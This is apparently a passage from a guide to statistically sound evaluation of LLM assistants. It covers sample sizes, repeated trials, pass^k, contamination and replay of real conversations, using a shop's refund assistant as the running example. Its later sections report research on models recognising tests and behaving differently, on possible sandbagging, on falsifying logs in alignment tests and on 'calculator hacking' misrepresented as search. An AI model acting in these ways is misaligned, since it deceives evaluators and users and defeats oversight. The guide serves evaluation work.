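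Weighting tasks can also widen the margin of error. The manager's earlier estimate of 84%, which weighted 40 tasks by their share of real traffic, has a margin of about 14 points. Most of that comes from ordinary refunds, which are 70% of requests but have only ten tasks. She would need more ordinary refund tasks to estimate the overall rate well.

The formula is less dependable for small suites. If the assistant passes all 20 of 20 tasks, the standard error is zero, as if the result were certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of known systems and found that, with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. For a single pass rate they recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927:

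(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 and p the observed rate

For 20 passes out of 20, this gives a range of 84% to 100%. For 40 out of 50, it gives 67% to 89%, close to the result of the simpler calculation.

### Telling 80% from 85%

Suppose the next version's true pass rate is 85%. By convention, a test should raise a false alarm only 5% of the time when two versions are equally good, and should detect a real difference of the chosen size 80% of the time (80% power). To meet both conditions, the difference has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. If each version gets its own random set of n tasks,

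n = 2.80² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05² ≈ 900

The manager would need about 1,800 tasks in all. Running both versions on the same tasks lowers the number, because a hard task then counts against both and only the tasks on which they differ affect the comparison. If the new version passes 10% of tasks that the old one fails, and fails 5% that the old one passes,

n = 2.80² × (0.10 + 0.05 − 0.05²) / 0.05² ≈ 460

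Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard and found that pairing cut the required number of questions by a median factor of 2.15. Several common sample-size calculators report a figure for each separate group. Kotawala warns that adjusting this figure for pairing by multiplying it by one minus the correlation between the two models' scores gives half the correct number. For example, to tell a score of 65% from one of 60% with a correlation of 0.3, a user would get 515 questions instead of 1,028.

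The number of tasks rises steeply as the difference shrinks (the shares of fixed and broken tasks are illustrative):

| True change | Tasks fixed | Tasks broken | Same tasks for both | Separate tasks for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% to 80% | 30% | 5% | 36 | 50 |
| 70% to 80% | 15% | 5% | 150 | 290 |
| 80% to 85% | 10% | 5% | 460 | 900 |
| 80% to 82% | 7% | 5% | 2,300 | 6,000 |

Anthropic advises starting with 20 to 50 tasks because changes early in development often have large effects, which a small suite can detect. This fits the top row. A mature assistant improves by a few points at a time, which corresponds to the lower rows. According to *AI Evals*, sets that teams run repeatedly often grow to 100 or more examples, depending on how many are needed to cover important workflows and known failures. A set of 100 is still too small to detect a five-point change in one run. Miller suggests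 about 1,000 questions for a new evaluation, based on an example where the goal is to detect a three-point difference.

I don't think the manager has to write 1,000 tasks. A public benchmark has to rank similar models by their scores alone, but she can read every task whose result changed. If the new version refuses a refund because it counted from the order date, she has found a fault without a significance test. She needs that many tasks only to claim that the assistant now fails less often overall. Kotawala found that even MMLU-Pro, with 12,032 questions, could not detect four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in its top ten with 80% power.

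*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) offers a rule of thumb based on comparisons of many pairs of models. On most benchmarks, the standard error of the difference between two models' scores on the same questions is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. With 50 tasks and pass rates near 80%, the manager can therefore expect the margin on the difference to also be about 11 points.

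### More trials or more tasks

These calculations assume one trial per task, but an assistant can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another. Small differences early in a run can cause this. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of a coding agent that were identical for the first 93 tokens (words or pieces of words). One run then searched a single file and didn't fix the bug, while the other searched a whole directory and did.

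Miller separates this variation between trials from the variation between tasks, which exists because some tasks are harder than others. With K trials of each of n tasks,

variance of the average = (variance between tasks + variance between trials / K) / n

More trials shrink only the second term. Suppose that, at a pass rate of 80%, the two variances are 0.06 and 0.10 (illustrative):

| Tasks | Trials of each | Total trials | 95% margin |
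|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 11.1 points |
| 50 | 5 | 250 | 7.8 points |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 7.1 points |
| 250 | 1 | 250 | 5.0 points |

With 50 tasks, no number of trials can bring the margin below 6.8 points. For the same total of 250 trials, new tasks reduce the margin more than repeats do, but they take more work because someone has to write them. The manager should average the trials for each task, then calculate the standard error from those 50 averages. If she treated the 250 trials as 250 separate tasks, she would report a margin of 5.0 points instead of 7.8.

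Repeats are more useful for comparing two versions on the same tasks, because pairing removes much of the variation between tasks. Wang found that most of the remaining variation in paired comparisons usually came from differences between trials. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest significant difference between two typical models was about 11 points when they answered separate questions once each. Pairing reduced it to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging many answers reduced it to between 2 and 4. All of Wang's data come from tests with correct answers, so the pattern may not hold for behaviours such as sycophancy.

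The number of trials needed also depends on the claim. If the manager wants to know only whether a change affected these 50 tasks, as with a regression suite, variation between tasks doesn't matter, and enough trials will answer the question. Bjarnason and colleagues ran several coding agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. They calculate that, at the median level of noise, detecting a two-point improvement takes nine runs per agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. Those figures apply to the same 500 tasks, so a claim that an agent is better at fixing bugs in general also has to account for the choice of tasks.

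A small pilot can show whether to add more tasks or more trials per task. If the manager runs 20 tasks five times each and nearly all of them pass every time or fail every time, she will learn little from more trials and should write more tasks. More trials will help if many of the tasks pass two or three times out of five.

Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, is a poor substitute for repeated trials. Bjarnason and colleagues still found differences between runs at a temperature of zero. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because doing so changes the system being tested and may replace variation between trials of the same task with variation between tasks.

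### One success or several in a row

Two measures describe how an agent does over repeated trials. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed. Yao and colleagues introduced the second for jobs such as customer service, where consistency matters. If an assistant passes a task 75% of the time,

pass@3 = 1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98%

pass^3 = 0.75³ ≈ 42%

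The shop should care more about pass^k because it can't issue three refunds and keep the best one, whereas a programmer can generate three fixes and keep whichever passes the tests. Each customer still has a 75% chance of success, but the chance that three customers with the same request all get the right result is 42%.

An average pass rate isn't enough to calculate either measure for a whole suite. If the assistant always passes half the tasks and passes the other half 50% of the time, its average is also 75%, but pass^3 is (1 + 0.125)/2, or 56%. The evaluator therefore has to estimate the measure for each task and then average. For a task with c successes in n trials,

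pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k) and pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. With eight successes in ten trials, pass^3 is 56/120, or 47%. Cubing the observed 80% would give 51%, and that shortcut is too high on average. The formulas also require every trial to start from the same state, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out, which is another reason to reset the practice database.

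Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, including refunds. The results for three of them show how much an average can hide:

| Model | pass@1 | pass^20 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Claude leads Kimi by nine points on a single attempt and by 30 points on pass^20, which requires 20 successes in a row. If Claude had a 66.5% chance of success on every task, its pass^20 would be close to zero, so its successes must be concentrated in tasks it almost always completes. Requiring more successes in a row also magnifies faults in the test. If a simulated customer or a grader wrongly fails 1% of trials at random, a perfect assistant would score only 82% on pass^20.

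### Variants of one scenario

A language model can turn ten refund scenarios into 100 tasks by changing the product, the customer's name and the wording. Results for variants of the same scenario aren't independent, so the 100 tasks contain less information than 100 unrelated ones. For m variants of each scenario and a correlation of r between their scores, the variance of the pass rate is larger by a factor of

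1 + (m − 1)r

When tasks come in groups of related variants, the design effect measures how much the correlation within groups increases the variance of the average score. It follows from Miller's formula for grouped questions when all the groups are the same size. With ten variants per group and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so 100 tasks give about as much information as 100/5.5, or about 18, independent ones. At a pass rate of 80%, the margin of error is about 18 points, compared with 8 points from the simple formula, which treats all the tasks as independent.

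Writing more variants of each scenario barely helps. Ten scenarios would be worth only 10/0.5 = 20 independent tasks, even with unlimited variants. Twenty scenarios with five variants each also make 100 tasks, but are worth 33 independent ones. The same applies to a Bloom suite with a low diversity setting, and to several tasks from one combination in the manager's generation grid.

MGSM has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages. Miller found that accounting for this grouping raised one model's standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. By the formula above, that implies a correlation of about 0.28 within each group, so the 2,500 questions give about as much precision as 700 independent ones. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the same adjustment tripled the standard error.

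The manager can estimate the margin from her own results by resampling. She draws ten scenarios at random from her ten, allowing repeats, and calculates the pass rate over all their variants. She repeats this thousands of times to see how much the pass rate varies. She has to keep each scenario's variants together, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does with paraphrases of the same question. With only ten scenarios, the estimate will be rough. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of small grouped tests, even standard errors adjusted for the groups were too small, and only a Bayesian model of the groups gave reliable intervals.

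### Choosing the most informative tasks

A team with a large suite may want to run only part of it after each change. A random subset is the simplest choice, but item response theory, which comes from educational testing, can sometimes find a better one. A common version gives each system an ability θ, and each task a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which is how sharply the task separates stronger systems from weaker ones:

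P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

information = a² × P × (1 − P)

A task is most informative about a system that has a 50% chance of passing it. If the chance is 95%, the task provides about a fifth as much information.

Builders use this either to choose one short test for every system or to adapt the test to each system. For a single short test, *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes ranking tasks by their total information across models already tested, or adding tasks one at a time, each time choosing the one that most reduces the remaining uncertainty. An adaptive test updates the estimate of a system's ability after each answer and then picks the most informative remaining task. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), the most informative questions in one benchmark changed from very easy to very hard as a model trained, so a fixed selection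 would have become less useful.

*Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) surveys the drawbacks of adaptive tests. They take longer because each choice waits for earlier results, and they give different systems different tasks, which makes the systems harder to compare. The selected tasks may also not represent the full suite. Wang doubts that any small set of questions can give a reliable signal when results vary a lot between trials. A team can check whether selection is worthwhile by following *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which chose items using one group of models, tested the selection on other models, and compared it with 100 random sets of the same size.

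The shop probably has too few versions of its assistant to estimate each task's difficulty and discrimination well. It also shouldn't use these methods on its regression suite, because the first tasks the formula would drop are the ones every version has passed.

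## Keeping tests realistic, unseen and hard enough

A refund suite that gives sound results in June can mislead the manager by December, even if its tasks stay the same. According to Anthropic, tests of behaviour become obsolete because their questions get into the training data of new models, or because models improve until the tests no longer measure anything of interest. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and may then behave differently.

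### Questions that models have already seen

People copy published test questions into articles, forum posts and code repositories, and developers collect those pages as training data. A model may then recall an answer instead of working it out.

Developers can look for this contamination by searching their training data for long runs of words that also appear in the test. The search misses translations and paraphrases, and outsiders can rarely do it because few developers release their training data. Some test builders put a "canary", a unique string of random characters, in every test file. If a model can complete the string, it has almost certainly trained on a copy of a test file. This check can miss models that saw the questions on a page that left the string out.

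Outsiders can give a model the first half of a question and see whether it finishes it word for word. They can also look for details that nobody could work out from the task, such as the parameter name that GPT-5.2 had memorized in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified.

To estimate how much contamination raises a score, an evaluator can write new questions to the same plan as the old ones. The new questions may be harder by accident, so the comparison also needs a "clean" model, whose training ended before anyone published the old ones:

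inflation = (suspect model's score on old questions − its score on new ones) − (clean model's score on old questions − its score on new ones)

Suppose the suspect model scores 90% on the old questions and 76% on the new ones, while the clean model scores 70% and 66%. The new questions seem to be about four points harder, which leaves ten points of the suspect model's 14-point drop as inflation. With 100 old and 100 new questions, the margin of error would be about 16 points, so the ten points could be due to chance. With 1,000 of each, the margin would be about five points.

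Builders have three main protections, and each leaves a gap:

| Protection | What it prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the questions private | Copies on public web pages | Outsiders can't check for broken tasks, and testing a hosted model sends the questions to its developer |
| Writing fresh questions | Training on them before they existed | They age with each new model, and one batch may be harder than the last |
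| Regenerating questions | Recall of exact wording and numbers | A model can still learn the pattern that all the versions share |

The shop's tasks are private, so web pages are a smaller risk than a coding assistant that can read the test files. Regenerating the tasks with new details is still an easy check. If the shop's assistant passes the task about a kettle delivered 12 days ago but fails when the item is a toaster delivered 13 days ago, it has probably memorized the example instead of learning the rule. Bloom goes further by writing new scenarios on every run.

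### Tests that have become too easy

Agents solved nearly all of CORE-Bench's hardest level within 15 months of the benchmark's launch. The best agent solved about 20% of it in September 2024, and Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, reached 51%. In December 2025, the team declared the benchmark solved after Claude Opus 4.5's regraded score reached 95%, with about two of 44 tasks still unsolved.

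With so few tasks left, the benchmark can hardly show that a later model is better. If two models are equally good, each task on which they differ is as likely to favour one as the other. The chance that all k of those tasks favour the same model is

2 × 0.5^k

If two versions of a model are equally good, the chance that every task on which their results differ favours the same version is 50% for two such tasks, 6% for five and 3% for six. With one trial per task, a new version must therefore pass at least six tasks that the old version failed to meet the usual 5% standard for an improvement, even if it fails none that the old version passed.

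For the shop's 20 capability tasks, this means writing harder ones by the time the assistant passes about 14. Tasks it passes reliably can move to the regression suite if failing them later would hurt customers. OpenAI still reports a standard test of whether models refuse requests for prohibited content, but its recent models score near the top, so the test now works as a regression check.

A score can also stop rising because the tasks are too short. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* (May 2026) describes how the coding-tools company Qodo saw no improvement on its tests when Claude Opus 4.5 came out, although the model was much better at longer tasks. Harder versions of the same short tasks might not have revealed the gain, so a team should vary length as well as difficulty.

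### Tests that models recognise

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In a 2025 study, nine models read 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets and judged which came from tests. According to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Some models also named the benchmark a transcript came from.

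Researchers at OpenAI later compared three ways of measuring awareness. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, applied all three to GPT-5.2:

| What they measured | Real use | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, shown the transcript, calls it a test | 5.4% | 98.9% to 100% |
| The model's reasoning states that someone is testing its alignment | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
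| The model's reasoning discusses how someone might grade or oversee it | 0.12% | 0.84% to 76% |

The top row shows what the model can detect when asked, though it may not consider the question during a task. The other rows include only unprompted thoughts that the model wrote down. To interpret a claim that a model is "20% evaluation-aware", readers therefore need to know which measure produced the figure.

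A model can become more aware of being tested without anyone training it to. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, described an experimental training run that was part of making OpenAI's o3 model. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) gives more detail. The run came before any safety training and taught the model to solve hard tasks, none of which were alignment tasks. Over the run, the share of alignment-test responses in which the model reasoned that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. On capability tests, the share stayed at zero.

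A fall in how often a model reasons about grading or oversight is harder to interpret. In one of the alignment tests, which gives the model a motive to falsify a log, such reasoning fell from 54.9% of samples at the end of that run to 2.7% in the released version of o3, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI couldn't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing such thoughts down.

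The same doubt applies to more recent figures. Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol voiced awareness of alignment tests in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, according to the news site Forkast. But GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to the system card (safety report) that OpenAI released with the model in November 2026, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In its October safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google also found much more awareness than before, with mixed evidence about its effect, according to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*. Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers can detect, Kumari writes in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. These reports use different tests and measures, so their results don't form a single trend.

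### Why awareness can bias a score either way

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a test of whether agents respect warnings and in similar situations in real coding sessions. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). People usually worry about the opposite, that a model will behave better when it thinks someone is watching.

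A model's guess about the purpose of a test seems to matter more than its awareness of being tested. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in their material, perhaps because they took a genuine warning for a trick. These are only correlations, but Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment. Telling the agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, while naming the right or wrong purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The test and real situations were only approximately matched, so the size of the gaps is less certain than their direction.

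A simple calculation shows how the same level of awareness can push a score up or down. Suppose the refund assistant follows the policy in 80% of trials when it suspects nothing, and suspects a test in 60% of trials. If it guesses that the test is about policy, it passes 95% of the time. If it guesses that the test is about pleasing upset customers, it passes 50% of the time. The expected score is

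0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × (share of right guesses × 95% + share of wrong guesses × 50%)

The suite gives a pass rate of 86% if 90% of the guesses are right and 67% if only 20% are right. The assistant's pass rate with unsuspecting customers is 80% in both cases.

Awareness can also distort tests of ability. A model might deliberately underperform ("sandbag") on a test of dangerous skills because it expects a high score to bring tighter monitoring or prevent its release. A low score is then weak evidence that the model lacks the skill.

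Removing trials in which the model suspected a test may help. Anthropic found that filtering out such trials, along with unrealistic ones, made Bloom's suites better at bringing out the behaviour under study. However, the remaining conversations are no longer a random sample, and the filter misses those in which the model suspected a test but didn't say so. The manager should report the results with and without the filtered trials, and look for what gave the test away. Some giveaways are easy to fix, such as a customer called "Test User" or an order database with only one order.

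### Replaying real conversations

A team can avoid most of these clues by starting from a real conversation. It cuts the conversation just after one of the user's messages, has the new model write the next reply, and grades that reply. OpenAI described "production evaluations" of this kind in December 2025, and Williams and colleagues published a much larger study in July 2026. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and measured 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about a tool. They used the rate of each kind among the new replies to forecast its rate after release. They then checked each forecast by using the same grader to score real conversations with the released model.

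GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations and 5.4% of the real ones as tests. The forecasts were typically too high or too low by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). When a rate changed by at least half from one model to the next, replay predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. Replay was right 92% of the time on the kinds of misbehaviour also covered by OpenAI's older test, which used deliberately difficult prompts and was right 54% of the time.

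Those figures exclude the kinds of misbehaviour whose rates barely changed, and nobody knows before release which kinds those will be. Over all 20 kinds, replay's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better on average than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. Replay is still worth doing, because assuming no change can never give warning of one.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Replay would have revealed the behaviour before GPT-5.1 introduced it, but for GPT-5.4 it predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, when the rate in real use was 35.2. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, which should have reproduced its real rates. Most of the large errors turned out to come from differences between the replay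 software and the live system. Without those differences, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5.

Replay also tends to miss rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure anything rarer than one case in 200,000 messages. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it. So the shop would still write tests for an unapproved $5,000 refund.

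Replay normally tests a single reply, because the rest of the recorded conversation may not fit what the new model says. If the new refund assistant asks for a photo of the kettle where the old one asked for an order number, the customer's recorded answer no longer fits, and her replies have to be simulated from then on. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating further turns didn't noticeably improve their forecasts of how often each kind of misbehaviour occurred. That finding may not apply to tests of whether a refund was handled correctly, which often depends on the whole conversation.

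### Privacy and access to real conversations

Williams and colleagues used conversations only from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, business accounts, API traffic and, for technical reasons, conversations with attached files. They removed identifying details automatically and reported only totals. The forecasts therefore apply to this part of ChatGPT's traffic, and business customers may see different rates.

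Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's conversations, but they can replay public ones, such as those in WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024 whose participants agreed to publication. Forecasts based on 100,000 WildChat conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models behaved better 63.9% of the time, which is better than guessing but a weak basis for choosing between similar models.

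### Replaying tool use

An agent's replies depend on its tools, and the recording contains results only for the calls that the old model made. The 2026 paper *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* compares two simple solutions, one that gives the new model the recorded results and one that runs the tools again on live systems. Recorded results are safe and inexpensive, but there are none for calls that only the new model makes. Live systems have changed since the recording. If the shop replayed a June conversation in July, the assistant would find that the customer already had her refund. It could also pay out real money.

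OpenAI tested a third solution on about 120,000 of its employees' sessions with its coding agent, Codex. A language model simulated the tool results, using the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool calls and read-only access to some live services. Another model was given a real continuation and a simulated one and asked to pick the real one. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these sources and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them. Random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time.

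That is good evidence that the simulation seemed realistic to GPT-5.4, which made the picks, but a stronger model may notice more. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) warns that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models can look artificial to the next. Even a replay of real conversations can look artificial if the simulated tool results contradict each other. The shop can avoid such contradictions more easily because its five tools read from a few tables. It can restore the order records to their state at the time of the conversation and run practice copies of the tools on them.

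### Do test results predict live results?

A company can check its tests with a live experiment, or A/B test, in which it gives the new version to randomly chosen customers and compares the outcomes. At Spotify, about 12% of these experiments lead the company to release a change because it improved something. Teams roll back about 42% of launched experiments to avoid worsening secondary measures, such as crashes, session length or user retention. Spotify says no offline test had flagged those problems.

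This shows that a good test result isn't enough to release a change safely. It doesn't show how well offline tests predict the qualities they measure, since a judge that scores how relevant a recommendation is has no information about crashes. The figure also covers Spotify's experiments in general, not only changes to products built on language models.

We also can't tell from the 42% rollback rate whether offline tests are useful, because it leaves out the changes the tests stopped. Suppose teams propose 1,420 changes, of which 840 are harmful, and the tests stop half of the harmful ones. Of the 1,000 changes that reach an experiment, 420 are harmful, so the rollback rate is 42%. The rate would be the same if teams proposed 1,000 changes, 420 of them harmful, and the tests stopped none. Some rollbacks may also be false alarms. With ten unrelated measures and a 5% false-alarm rate on each,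 about 40% of harmless changes would set off at least one alarm, unless the company adjusts for the number of measures.

Direct comparisons of test and live results are rarer. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) compared four versions of a customer-service agent at Nubank, a Brazilian bank, using 1,000 real and 250 simulated conversations for each. The same judge model scored both sets. The simulation ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the middle two. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.74, which the researchers, some of whom work for the simulator's vendor, call high. But a random ordering of four versions would match the real ranking at least as well one time in six. A simpler simulator, made by prompting a language model, ranked the best version last.

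The simulated customers also wrote far more than real ones. In 89% of real conversations, the customer wrote no more than 50 words in total, compared with 22% of simulated ones. A test with such talkative customers could miss an agent's failure to ask for missing details.

Nubank then used simulation to develop a successor agent. In a live test against the older agent, the share of customers who finished without asking for a human rose by 4.9 points, and satisfaction rose sharply. The simulations had compared the successor with an early version of itself and found a 6.4-point fall in unnecessary transfers to humans. Because the comparisons were different, the live gain doesn't show whether that fall also happened with real customers. The team also released only candidates it had selected with the help of simulation, so nobody knows whether a rejected one would have done better.

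OpenAI reports that improving its models' performance on tests made from real incidents led to safer behaviour in use. It also rebuilt its monitoring in the same period, so it is hard to judge how much the tests contributed.

The shop can collect better evidence by writing down, before each release, which failures it expects to become rarer and by how much. During the live test, it can run the same graders on both versions' real conversations, as Spotify recommends, and compare those scores with refunds, complaints and repeat calls. If the judge scores the new handover summaries higher but employees ask customers to repeat themselves just as often, the judge is rewarding something that doesn't help. The shop should also occasionally run a small live test of a version that scored slightly worse but is safe to use, because otherwise it will never find out when its suite rejects a better assistant.
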